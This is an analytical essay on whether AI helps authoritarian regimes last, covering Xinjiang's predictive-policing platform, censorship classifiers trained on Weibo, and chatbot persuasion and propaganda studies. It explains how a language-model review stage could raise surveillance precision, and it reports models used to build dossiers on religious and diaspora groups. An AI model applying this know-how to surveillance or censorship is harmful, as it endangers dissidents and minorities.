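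Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the precision. If *b* is the share of the population who are organisers (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *bd*/[*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

In the example, precision is about 0.9%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase it only to about 1%, because false alarms would still far outnumber the 1,000 organisers. For half the flags to be correct with 90% detection, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 11,000.

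A real search in Xinjiang followed a similar pattern. *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) reports that the platform screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app known in English as Zapya, because some people had used it to spread violent videos. The platform flagged 40,557 users with "harmful tags", about 2% of the total. Yet the bulletin's breakdown lists only 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations. Local officials were to check the 40,557 one by one and report within three days. If they couldn't rule out suspicion, they were to send the person for "concentrated training".

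The precision of this search is unknown, partly because it depends on whom the authorities were looking for. It was probably very low if they were looking for terrorists, and higher if they regarded any unofficial imam as an enemy, since the bulletin lists thousands of unofficial imams. A government can therefore make its software look more accurate by widening its definition of an opponent.

### Why a regime may accept the errors

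A court that jailed everyone flagged in the invented example would be wrong in more than 99 cases out of 100. Defence lawyers would soon notice, and the flags would become worthless as evidence. In Xinjiang, courts appear to have had no say in who was sent to the camps. Human Rights Watch found that police and other officials made these decisions on their own, and that detainees had no right to a lawyer or a trial.

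The software can also deter dissent despite its errors. Under 1% of the people it flags are organisers, so a flag is useless in court. But someone deciding whether to organise cares about their own chance of being flagged, which is 90% if they organise and 1% if they don't, so they have a very strong reason to stay quiet.

Vague rules can add to this fear. A former Xinjiang resident told Human Rights Watch that people didn't know which apps or websites counted as unlawful. Many others avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours. When the rules are unclear, cautious people also avoid things the government hasn't forbidden.

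Software makes it easy to produce suspects, and detention without trial requires little legal process, but a government still has to pay many people to deal with those suspects. Kang reports that Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers and equipped more than 7,000 police outposts. Elsewhere in China, police claimed to have spent about $37,000 stopping one farming family from petitioning Beijing about its land. At that price, dealing with each of the roughly 100,000 people flagged in the invented example would cost about $3.7 billion.

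### When errors create opponents

Detaining people who were wrongly flagged could also create new opposition. Suppose the police in the invented example detain everyone who is flagged. They would remove 900 organisers but also detain 99,990 people who were not organising anything. If 1% of those people later became organisers because of how the state treated them, the state would face about 1,000 new organisers, more than it removed. Any rate above about 0.9% would leave it worse off, and that threshold would be lower if detainees' relatives also turned against the government.

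A regime can delay this reaction by keeping people locked up, or weaken it by watching them after their release. Xinjiang's authorities did both, and also flagged detainees' relatives. They targeted a minority in one region, while the state could draw money and police from the rest of the country. A government that treated most of its population this way would have fewer loyal people to work as guards.

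Random arrests reduce the reward for obedience. In 2019 an official involved in running the platform told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had set arrest quotas. He and his colleagues first detained people they suspected of supporting terrorism, but later picked up drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy. In the invented example, organising raises a person's risk of being flagged by 89 percentage points. If quotas raised the risk for quiet people to 50%, organising would add only 40 points. Some entries on the Aksu list concern things people could no longer change, such as having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and punishing people for them does not reward good behaviour now.

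The official also said there were too many checks to do properly, so he and his colleagues began asking leading questions ("you were working the fields?") and recording that all was well. He said everyone wanted to leave. The enforcers were afraid too. Kang describes a young police officer who had sent many people to the camps before the platform flagged him as well. Frightened officials may obey orders, but they are unlikely to tell their superiors that the software is wrong.

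### A model of preventive repression

Xinjiang shows that a state can use such a system to detain people on a huge scale, but not whether the system makes the state last longer. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to study that question. In its model, a government chooses how much effort *r* to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort *p* to put into organising. They choose at the same time, because neither can see exactly what the other is doing.

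The government stops the group from organising with probability *S*(*r*), which rises with its effort. If it fails, the group brings the government down with probability *G*(*p*), which rises with the group's effort. The government therefore falls with probability

[1 − *S*(*r*)]*G*(*p*).

Each player gets a payoff of 1 for the outcome it wants and 0 otherwise, with a deduction for its effort. Better technology reduces the deduction for extra effort for both players. Mobile phones, for instance, let activists talk to one another but also let the police listen to them and locate them.

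The government represses more when it expects more organising, because it has more to lose if it fails to stop the group early, while the opposition organises less when it expects more repression, because its work is more likely to be wasted. Better technology always increases preventive repression in this model, because it makes repression easier and leads the government to expect a more active opposition. Its effect on how much the opposition organises is uncertain, because organising becomes easier but also more likely to fail.

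A simple version with invented numbers shows what this means for survival. Let *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*, and let the players' efforts cost *cr*²/2 and *kp*²/2. The government does best when *p* = *cr*, and the opposition when 1 − *r* = *kp*. Solving the two equations together gives

*r* = 1/(1 + *ck*) and *p* = *c*/(1 + *ck*).

| Situation | *c* | *k* | Chance of stopping the group early | Opposition effort (*p*) | Chance that the government falls |
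|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Both costs halve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
| Only organising gets cheaper | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.67 | 22% |
| Organising is very costly | 1 | 8 | 11% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Organising then gets much cheaper, repression slightly | 0.9 | 1 | 53% | 0.47 | 22% |

When both costs halve, the government becomes much safer. It also becomes slightly safer when technology helps only the opposition, because it responds with much more repression. It would still rather ban the technology, since that repression is expensive. Dragu and Lupu prove that a government is always worse off with technology that helps only its opponents.

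The last two rows show the opposite outcome. Organising is at first so difficult that the government barely needs to repress anyone. New technology then makes organising much easier and repression slightly easier, which more than doubles the chance that the government falls. Dragu and Lupu show that better technology makes a government more likely to stop opponents before they organise, but not that it always makes the government more likely to survive.

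The result also assumes that repression never makes anyone angrier, which Xinjiang gives reason to doubt. In the model, the opposition values the government's fall equally however harshly the government has behaved. Suppose instead, as another illustration, that this value is 1 + 3*r*. The opposition's best effort is then (1 − *r*)(1 + 3*r*)/*k*, which rises until *r* reaches one third and falls back to its original level when *r* reaches two thirds. Moderate repression therefore increases opposition, and only overwhelming repression, with *r* above two thirds, reduces it. That might help explain why a government that has begun mass detentions is reluctant to stop halfway.

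The model also leaves out false alarms, and it treats disobedient or exhausted officials only as part of the cost of repression. It doesn't include coups by insiders, which limit how far preventive repression can lower the exit rate, as they do for facial recognition.

Xinjiang can't settle these questions, because the software arrived along with the camps, the checkpoints and the extra police. The best reason to think the software itself mattered is economic. Under Mao, the state controlled people's movements by tying them to the place where they were registered, but this later became hard to combine with a market economy, which needs workers to move. Human Rights Watch argues that Xinjiang's system can restore much of that control while letting approved workers travel. If so, it removes one of the pressures that led the Chinese government to loosen its control after 1979.

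### Plans, purchases and working systems

The spread of such systems is easy to overstate, because suppliers advertise things they can't yet do and governments buy things they may never use properly. In a 2009 sales pitch, the American company IBM promised Chinese officials that its technology could "prevent problems before they happen". In 2017 CETC helped set up a laboratory in Xinjiang. The laboratory's list of research topics suggests that the police want to use phone and checkpoint records to learn how people interact, apparently to predict resistance, but the list doesn't show that they can do this yet.

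Human Rights Watch found stronger evidence in a January 2020 procurement document for a similar platform in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. The purchase was worth about 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million), but it isn't clear how the authorities use the system. The evidence is strongest for Xinjiang itself, where bulletins, detainee lists and interviews with officials show the platform in operation. Government offices there have also used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose people for factory work elsewhere in China. The more offices depend on the data, the harder it may be to shut the platform down, even if the campaign that produced it ends.

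### What language models could change

The Xinjiang rules use structured data, such as the length of a phone call or the owner of a car. Language models can also use free text, such as messages, petitions and officers' notes. Anthropic has disclosed that language models were used to compile dossiers on religious and diaspora groups, but compiling a dossier on a known target is a different task from finding unknown dissidents in a population of millions.

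The larger change might be that checking the flagged people would take fewer officials. Xinjiang needed huge numbers of them for this work, and many were tired and faked the checks. Suppose that a language model reviews the 100,890 people flagged in the earlier example, and that it too catches 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of others. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first system, 810 organisers and about 1,000 innocent people will remain on the list, and precision will rise from 0.9% to about 45%.

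Better precision would make the system more useful to a regime that wants to last. The regime would detain far fewer innocent people, and even if half of them became organisers, it would still have removed more opponents than it created. However, the two systems would probably make related mistakes. A model given the same police file will process the same foreign phone call and the same mistaken identity, and may produce a more convincing account from them. If it is also trained on earlier detentions, it could reproduce the officials' prejudices without the doubts that some officials had.

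## Automated censorship: models trained on Chinese social media

Software that predicts dissent works badly when people hide what they think out of fear. Censorship software has the same weakness, and a political scientist has used millions of real posts to test how serious it is.

In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese platforms soon suppressed discussion of the conversation. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law describes one case in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. A man joked about Xi's "immortality" to a colleague on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The message appeared in the desktop version of the app but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

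China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and human reviewers can't read everything they write. The biggest platforms, including WeChat and the microblogging site Weibo, therefore use AI to do much of the reviewing.

### How a censorship model works

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* explains that a platform's software checks every post against the list and acts on any that match. People get around such lists with puns, misspellings and words that sound alike, and the lists also catch harmless posts.

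A machine-learning model instead learns from labelled posts. For *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025), researchers at New York University took a random sample of Weibo posts, each labelled as censored or not, and trained several models to predict the label. The best was a version of BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of general text before the researchers trained it on the posts.

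The trained model gives each new post a sensitivity score, which estimates the probability that a censor would remove it. In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods the researchers tried, each word has a weight. The model adds the weights to a starting value to get a total *z*, and the score is

*s* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting value is −4, "square" adds 2, "everyone" adds 2 and "tonight" adds 1. A post containing only "square" scores 12%. A post containing all three scores 73%, although none of the words is forbidden.

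The platform must then choose a threshold above which it deletes posts. If deleting a harmless post costs *F* and missing a dangerous one costs *M*, deletion is worthwhile when *sM* is greater than (1 − *s*)*F*, or

*s* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing a prohibited post is nine times as bad for the censor as deleting a harmless one, the platform should delete any post with more than a 10% chance of being prohibited. If a tense anniversary makes a miss 99 times as bad, that threshold should fall to 1%, and the platform will delete many more harmless posts. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this tradeoff the "calibration dilemma" and argue that it pushes governments into cycles of tightening censorship and abruptly loosening it.

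People still review the posts that the software finds hard to classify. Their decisions can serve as labels for the next version of the model, which will also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

In *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human-led censorship. They concluded that its main strength was sorting information and profiling users on a large scale, which could also help the police flag individuals.

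### How deleting posts hinders collective action

The Chinese government tolerates some criticism online. It concentrates on removing posts that could lead to collective action, according to research that Karpa and colleagues summarise. This lets officials keep learning about complaints while making it harder for the people who complain to organise.

One reason this works is that people are more willing to protest when they think many others agree with them. Suppose that a share *D* of the population opposes the government, that everyone posts their opinion equally often, and that the censor deletes a share *c* of the critical posts. Among the posts that remain, the share that are critical is

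*D*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *Dc*).

For example, if 60% of people oppose the government and the censor deletes 90% of their posts, only 13% of the remaining posts are critical. Someone who judges public opinion by those posts, and would join a protest if at least 30% of people agreed, would stay at home even though 60% do. The censor can therefore deter people from protesting without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

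Readers could correct for this if they knew how many posts were missing, but they are less likely to do so when posts are deleted without notice, as the joke about Xi was. Censoring harmless material may also make people less bothered by the deletions. In *Normalization of Censorship*, Tony Zirui Yang (2025) found that when censors remove everyday content as well as political content, people come to see censorship as normal and less severe, which reduces the public reaction against it.

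### Eddie Yang's experiment

Censorship also changes what people write. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Purdue University political scientist Eddie Yang argues that this creates an "authoritarian data problem": people who fear repression hide their views, so their data are less useful for training AI. Yang tested the argument with an experiment on Chinese censorship.

Yang began with about 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, notes that the company is unnamed. The posts date from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, according to Cory Doctorow's summary of the research, *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (Pluralistic). Yang therefore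 treated them as a fairly honest record of opinion and used the company's model to determine which ones a censor would delete.

Yang simulated repression by altering this record. He varied how much users censored themselves by not posting, and how much they falsified their preferences by expressing views they didn't hold. More of either represented a more repressive state. The censorship AI became less accurate as simulated repression increased.

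The AI's performance dropped most in a simulated crisis, when users stopped hiding their views and the AI, trained on cautious posts, had to judge blunt ones. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), says the drop is larger in a crisis because people then "reveal their true preferences".

Yang next tried to restore the model's accuracy. Adding more posts from self-censoring users made almost no difference, because those users left out the same things. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government doesn't censor, improved accuracy significantly, but the model remained much less accurate than one trained on the full set of honest posts.

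These results depend on what counts as honest and accurate. Farrell describes Weibo posts as what people will say in public after decades of censorship, so even the early pandemic posts probably left things out. If so, the experiment may understate how much repression damages the data. The experiment also measures accuracy by agreement with one company's model, which may itself have missed new kinds of dissent.

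The simulation shows what happens if people hide their views, but not how much they would hide them under a given level of repression. Self-censorship is common. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4% of 523 respondents admitted to at least some self-censorship. They were also more careful when reposting than when commenting, which makes it harder to spread a call to protest.

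### A damping loop with a risk in crises

Yang's result describes a damping loop: more repression produces less honest data, which makes detection worse and so limits what further repression can achieve. A small model shows how this might work. Let *d* be the share of dissenting posts that the software catches, and *w* the share of the dissenting posts people would like to write that they actually write. Suppose that people hold back in proportion to the risk of being caught, so that

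*w* = 1 − *d*.

The software learns from what people write. Its detection rate next year is

*d*′ = *w*/(*w* + *κ*),

where *κ* measures how many examples it needs. It catches half the dissenting posts when *w* = *κ*.

With an invented value of 0.25 for *κ*, software trained while everyone writes freely catches 80% of dissenting posts. People then become cautious, and a version trained on their new posts catches only 44%. They relax a little, and the next version catches 69%. The swings get smaller and detection settles at about 61%.

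| Situation (invented numbers) | Dissenting posts caught | Share of intended posts that appear in ordinary times | Share that appear in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always write freely | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| People censor themselves | 61% | 15% | 39% |
| People censor themselves, but software needs fewer examples (*κ* = 0.1) | 73% | 7% | 27% |

Self-censorship makes the software worse but still helps the government in ordinary times. Only 15% of the intended dissenting posts appear, compared with 20% when everyone writes freely, because many people withhold their posts. In a crisis, they write everything they had held back, and 39% of it gets through. Yang's results suggest the true figure would be higher, because people would also write things unlike anything in the training data.

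Whether this entrenches a regime depends on how often crises happen and how dangerous they are. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of a crisis each year and 30% of crises topple it, so its exit rate is 3% a year. If censorship halves the chance of a crisis but raises the share that topple the regime to 50%, the exit rate falls to 2.5%. If that share rises to 70% instead, the exit rate rises to 3.5%. Yang's experiment suggests that censorship software performs worst in crises, but it can't show which case is closer to reality.

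### Do general language models solve the problem?

A language model trained on uncensored text from around the world may not need many examples of Chinese dissent to detect it. An official could describe in ordinary words what to look for, and the language model could apply the description to new posts. This would lower *κ* in the model above.

There are signs that someone is trying to automate censorship. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset that appears to be for classifying content related to public opinion. Its 38 categories range from sport and culture to politically controversial subjects. Some analysts think the dataset is part of an effort to replace thousands of human censors, but nobody has established exactly where it came from.

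In an article for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, Eddie Yang argues that changing the algorithms, computing power or amount of data won't solve the problem. One reason is that models can absorb censorship from their training text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) argues that a model trained on text that has survived censorship may be less likely to reflect prohibited views.

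A model can give censored answers and still be good at recognising dissent. For *The Party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute showed images to several Chinese and American models. One was a photograph of a march in support of the Dalai Lama. When asked about it in English, Alibaba's Qwen connected the march with a struggle for Tibetan autonomy and human rights. When asked in Traditional Chinese, it described the image briefly and then mostly affirmed that China's territory is inviolable. Baidu's Ernie declined to describe another image in English because of its "sensitive political content". Neither of these last two responses would inform a reader well, but a censor mainly needs software that can identify sensitive images.

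General models probably weaken the authoritarian data problem for familiar subjects such as Tibet, but they are likely to help less with newly invented jokes. Law points out that political talk inside China often differs sharply from talk on foreign platforms, and that foreign workers hired to write sensitive examples may not understand the slang used in China. The blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022 had no text for a classifier to analyze. Software could look for pictures of them once a person had noticed what they meant, but by then people in several cities had seen them.

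The supply of honest foreign data could also shrink. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argue that data from democracies are valuable for repressive AI. (In the other direction, Waight and Yang (2026) found that Chinese state media can influence chatbots abroad.) But people who fear their own government may be careful on foreign platforms too. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites research on Hong Kong Twitter users, many of whom deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political subjects after a new national security law. Another way to reduce what censors can learn, Law suggests, is for Chinese people posting abroad to write plainly, so that they don't supply examples of the coded language used at home.

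Law thinks AI has not removed the need for human censors and won't in the foreseeable future. He also thinks it is unclear whether AI has significantly cut China's spending on public security, which is known there as "stability maintenance". A Taiwanese institute put that spending at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than China's official military budget. Law is a campaigner looking for reasons for hope, and the 2019 figure is too old to show what recent language models can save. His point about new slang is stronger, since it fits Yang's results and doesn't depend on the models staying as they are.

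### Private messages and location data

A government could also look at private messages, which should be more honest because people often tell friends things they would never post. But this advantage fades once people learn that someone is reading their messages. The man whose joke vanished on WeChat has reason to be more careful next time, and so does everyone he told about it. The same damping loop then applies to private messages, perhaps with a delay.

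Records of movement and spending are harder to falsify than social media posts. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that transport networks, payment systems and smart-city projects all produce data for surveillance. People who feign support for the government online still leave records when they buy food and travel to work. They can leave their phones at home, but the police in Xinjiang treated giving up a smartphone as suspicious in itself.

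The authoritarian data problem affects these records less because they don't depend on what people are willing to say. They are most useful for following someone the police already suspect. Software that used them to find unknown opponents would lack reliable examples, as predictive policing in Xinjiang does. PRIO also emphasises that China's social control depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and informants, who can find out things that sensors don't record.

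### Do people want the missing information?

Imperfect censorship may still work if few people look for what it hides. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information. Students who were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news kept reading more of it after the encouragement ended, which changed their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes. They passed some of the information on to other students, but the effect was small.

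The students may have had little interest at first because they didn't know what they were missing. David Yang, who grew up in China, told the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, "I did not realize the censorship, the propaganda." On this view, censorship lowers demand for information as well as supply, so a government can survive many leaks in ordinary times.

But the effect of encouragement shows that demand can rise. A crisis might also raise it by giving people an urgent reason to find out what is happening. They would then start looking for forbidden information just as the censorship software was becoming less accurate. However, the experiment studied university students in Beijing, who aren't typical of the country, and it didn't take place during a crisis.

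### What rulers learn from their officials

Powerful people tend to hear what they want to hear, and censorship is one example of this problem. Ordinary people hide their opinions, and officials hide their failures. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that when people in Henan province tried to protest after a run on rural banks in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by turning their COVID-19 health codes red. Anyone in Beijing reading the health data would have seen a risk of infection instead of a banking scandal.

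Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models how such distortion can grow. A ruler has a plan, perhaps for steel or grain. Let *v* be the gap between actual output and the plan, with a shortfall counting as negative, and let *e* be the part of the gap that advisers conceal. The ruler sees only *v* − *e* and corrects what he sees. The gap therefore changes according to

d*v* = *α*(−*v* + *e*)d*t* + *σ*d*W*,

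where *α* is the strength of the correction and *σ*d*W* stands for random shocks such as bad weather.

Suppose the plan is 100 tonnes and output drops to 90. The advisers hide 8 tonnes of the shortfall and report 98. The ruler orders a small correction, which raises output until the reports reach 100. Real output is then only 92, but he sees no reason to do more.

Advisers are also unlikely to become more honest later. Admitting to the missing 8 tonnes would look like a sudden collapse in output, which the adviser would have to explain. Putkaradze therefore assumes in most of his analysis that deception never decreases, and that it grows when the country runs into difficulty. Control works well for a few months to a year and then slowly deteriorates, while the ruler still believes things are going reasonably well. This result requires the random shocks. Putkaradze also finds that the system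 is more stable when advisers quietly correct small lies while the numbers are fluctuating anyway.

He matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. The match shows that the model can reproduce a real history, but it is weak evidence that inaccurate reports were the cause. The period covers only 13 harvests, and the state was also forcing peasants onto collective farms, which could have damaged production even if every report to Stalin had been accurate.

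Farrell and two colleagues rejected the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that machine learning could turn the concentration of information from a handicap for dictatorships into a decisive advantage. They argued that officials will manipulate the numbers their careers depend on, and that software trained on those numbers will give bad answers.

Another objection, from a commenter on Farrell's article, is that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 using imperfect reports from local officials and informants, so it may not need especially good data to survive. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects bad information to bring the party down. It also means better information from AI might prolong the party's rule less than Harari's argument suggests.

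Farrell's objection is strongest when local officials supply the data. A ruler could bypass them by using satellite images to estimate the harvest or electricity use to check factory output. But somebody would still have to present the results, and an adviser afraid to report a bad harvest may be just as afraid to report a satellite estimate that shows one.

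## Automated propaganda: persuasion by conversational AI

Governments have long spread propaganda through schools, newspapers and television, but a broadcast is the same for everyone and can't respond when a viewer disagrees. A chatbot can argue with each citizen separately, answer objections and continue for as long as the person keeps typing. To help a regime last, it would have to change people's minds lastingly. There is strong evidence that chatbots can change minds, but much weaker evidence that the change endures.

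### Debating champions against chatbots

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then talked, typically for 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned human or AI model that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

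| Persuader | Number of people | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

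The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give away money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p. The experiment measured real behaviour, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing a vote or joining a militia.

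### What makes a model persuasive

The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started to appear in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups of humans and AI models, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

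An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, while some techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

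The 2025 study also measured what a propagandist would gain from better technology. Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 extra points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different further training, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the listener added about 0.4 points. This result gives little support to the idea that personal data make AI propaganda irresistible, although a state with years of surveillance records might do better than researchers with a questionnaire.

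Small models can be persuasive too. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A government therefore wouldn't need permission from a leading AI company to build a persuasive propaganda model.

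More persuasive models were often less accurate. Across the 2025 study, 81% of the AI's claims were mostly accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

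The models' persuasiveness did not seem to come from lying. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims. But people in the 2026 experiments were very bad at spotting them. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. A regime with a poor factual record could therefore use the same method as one with a good record.

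### How quickly the effect fades

One month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their newer experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

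AI therefore still led humans, but by only 1.5 points. Most of the persuasive effect also seems to disappear early, while a small part lasts longer. If 60% of the effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet participants in the newer experiments kept about 14%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and policies.

A government could have an AI talk to the same people every week. These conversations might build on one another, or people might grow tired of them and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research, and it matters more for entrenchment than whether AI beats a debating champion in a single conversation.

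### What state-linked campaigns have gained

Before generative AI, online propaganda required a lot of labour. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is only two or three items per person. The operation reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still disagree about its effect.

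*Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study led by Morgan Wack of Clemson University, examines DCWeekly.org, a site with ties to Russia that belonged to a network spreading pro-Kremlin stories. Wack's team analysed nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from before and after it began using AI and found that its output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site also covered a wider range of subjects after the switch. In a survey experiment, the newer articles were as persuasive as the older ones.

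That fits an earlier experiment with American respondents. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that even the older model GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda. However, comparing one site before and after it adopted AI can't rule out other causes of the growth, such as a larger budget. The site also published articles, whereas the experiments described above tested conversations. In the 2025 study, a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

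Publishing more does not guarantee more readers. Another Russian campaign, Doppelganger, experimented with AI and set up fake news outlets. Meta, which owns Facebook, considered it the largest and most persistent covert Russian operation it had seen since 2017. Yet CyberScoop reported that Meta's analysts had not seen real users share the fake outlets much on its platforms.

The operators of a third pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, emailed examples of their own fakes to hundreds of news and fact-checking organisations and asked them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. They apparently wanted to get the material onto a real outlet's website, even as part of a correction. Bluesky suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts, while X did little about them.

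These campaigns had to reach foreigners through platforms that might remove them. That barrier may be weakening in the United States. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that AI has made it cheaper for firms to offer such campaigns, and that three parts of the federal government have cut the offices that shared information about foreign campaigns with companies.

A government addressing its own citizens has fewer of these problems because it can use official apps and public services and doesn't need to hide. According to interviews in another study, *Generative Propaganda*, people who make political content in India often use AI openly to reduce their legal and reputational risks, and want to persuade people rather than deceive them. Evidence from covert foreign campaigns may therefore underestimate what a state could do at home.

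### Audiences that can look away

Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid survey-takers, and few citizens would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a government chatbot without being paid. If, for example, 5% of adults did so and the chatbot moved their opinions by 13 points, average opinion in the country would move by only 0.65 points. If the effect then faded as it did in the 2026 follow-up, less than 0.1 points would remain ten months later.

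The people who accepted might also already like the government, which would leave less room to persuade them. But participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, and they continued for seven on average, so some people evidently enjoy arguing about politics with an AI.

A government would not need to draw people into a conversation if it could put its arguments into chatbots they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations. They also note that research has not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, so it would be unwise to rely on people resisting such messages once they know the source.

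Rival messages are probably a bigger obstacle. Each participant heard from a single persuader, with no opponent to challenge its claims. In a free election, another party's chatbot could contact the same voter the next day. Friends and relatives would also be talking to the voter, while the experiments tested only persuasion by strangers. The experiments also did not test loyalty to a ruler. Reading 37 claims may sway someone who is undecided about a transport policy but may not win over someone whose brother is in prison for protesting.

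### A model of persuasion and drift

A small model shows what fading and rival messages mean for lasting control. Let *s* be the share of the population that supports the government, and *b* the share that would support it if nobody campaigned. Each month the government wins over a fraction *m* of its opponents, its rivals win over a fraction *n* of its supporters, and a fraction *d* of the gap between *s* and *b* closes by itself. Next month's support is therefore

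*s*′ = *s* + *m*(1 − *s*) − *ns* − *d*(*s* − *b*).

Support stops changing when these movements cancel out, which happens at

*s*\* = (*m* + *db*)/(*m* + *n* + *d*).

The table uses invented numbers. Without any campaign, 40% of people support the government, and a tenth of any gap closes each month.

| Situation | Opponents the government wins over each month (*m*) | Supporters its rivals win over each month (*n*) | Support in the steady state |
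|---|---|---|---|
| No campaigns | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Government campaigns alone | 10% | 0% | 70% |
| Both sides campaign | 10% | 10% | 47% |
| AI triples the government's effect, with no rival | 30% | 0% | 85% |
| AI triples the effect of both sides | 30% | 30% | 49% |
| AI triples only the government's effect | 30% | 10% | 68% |

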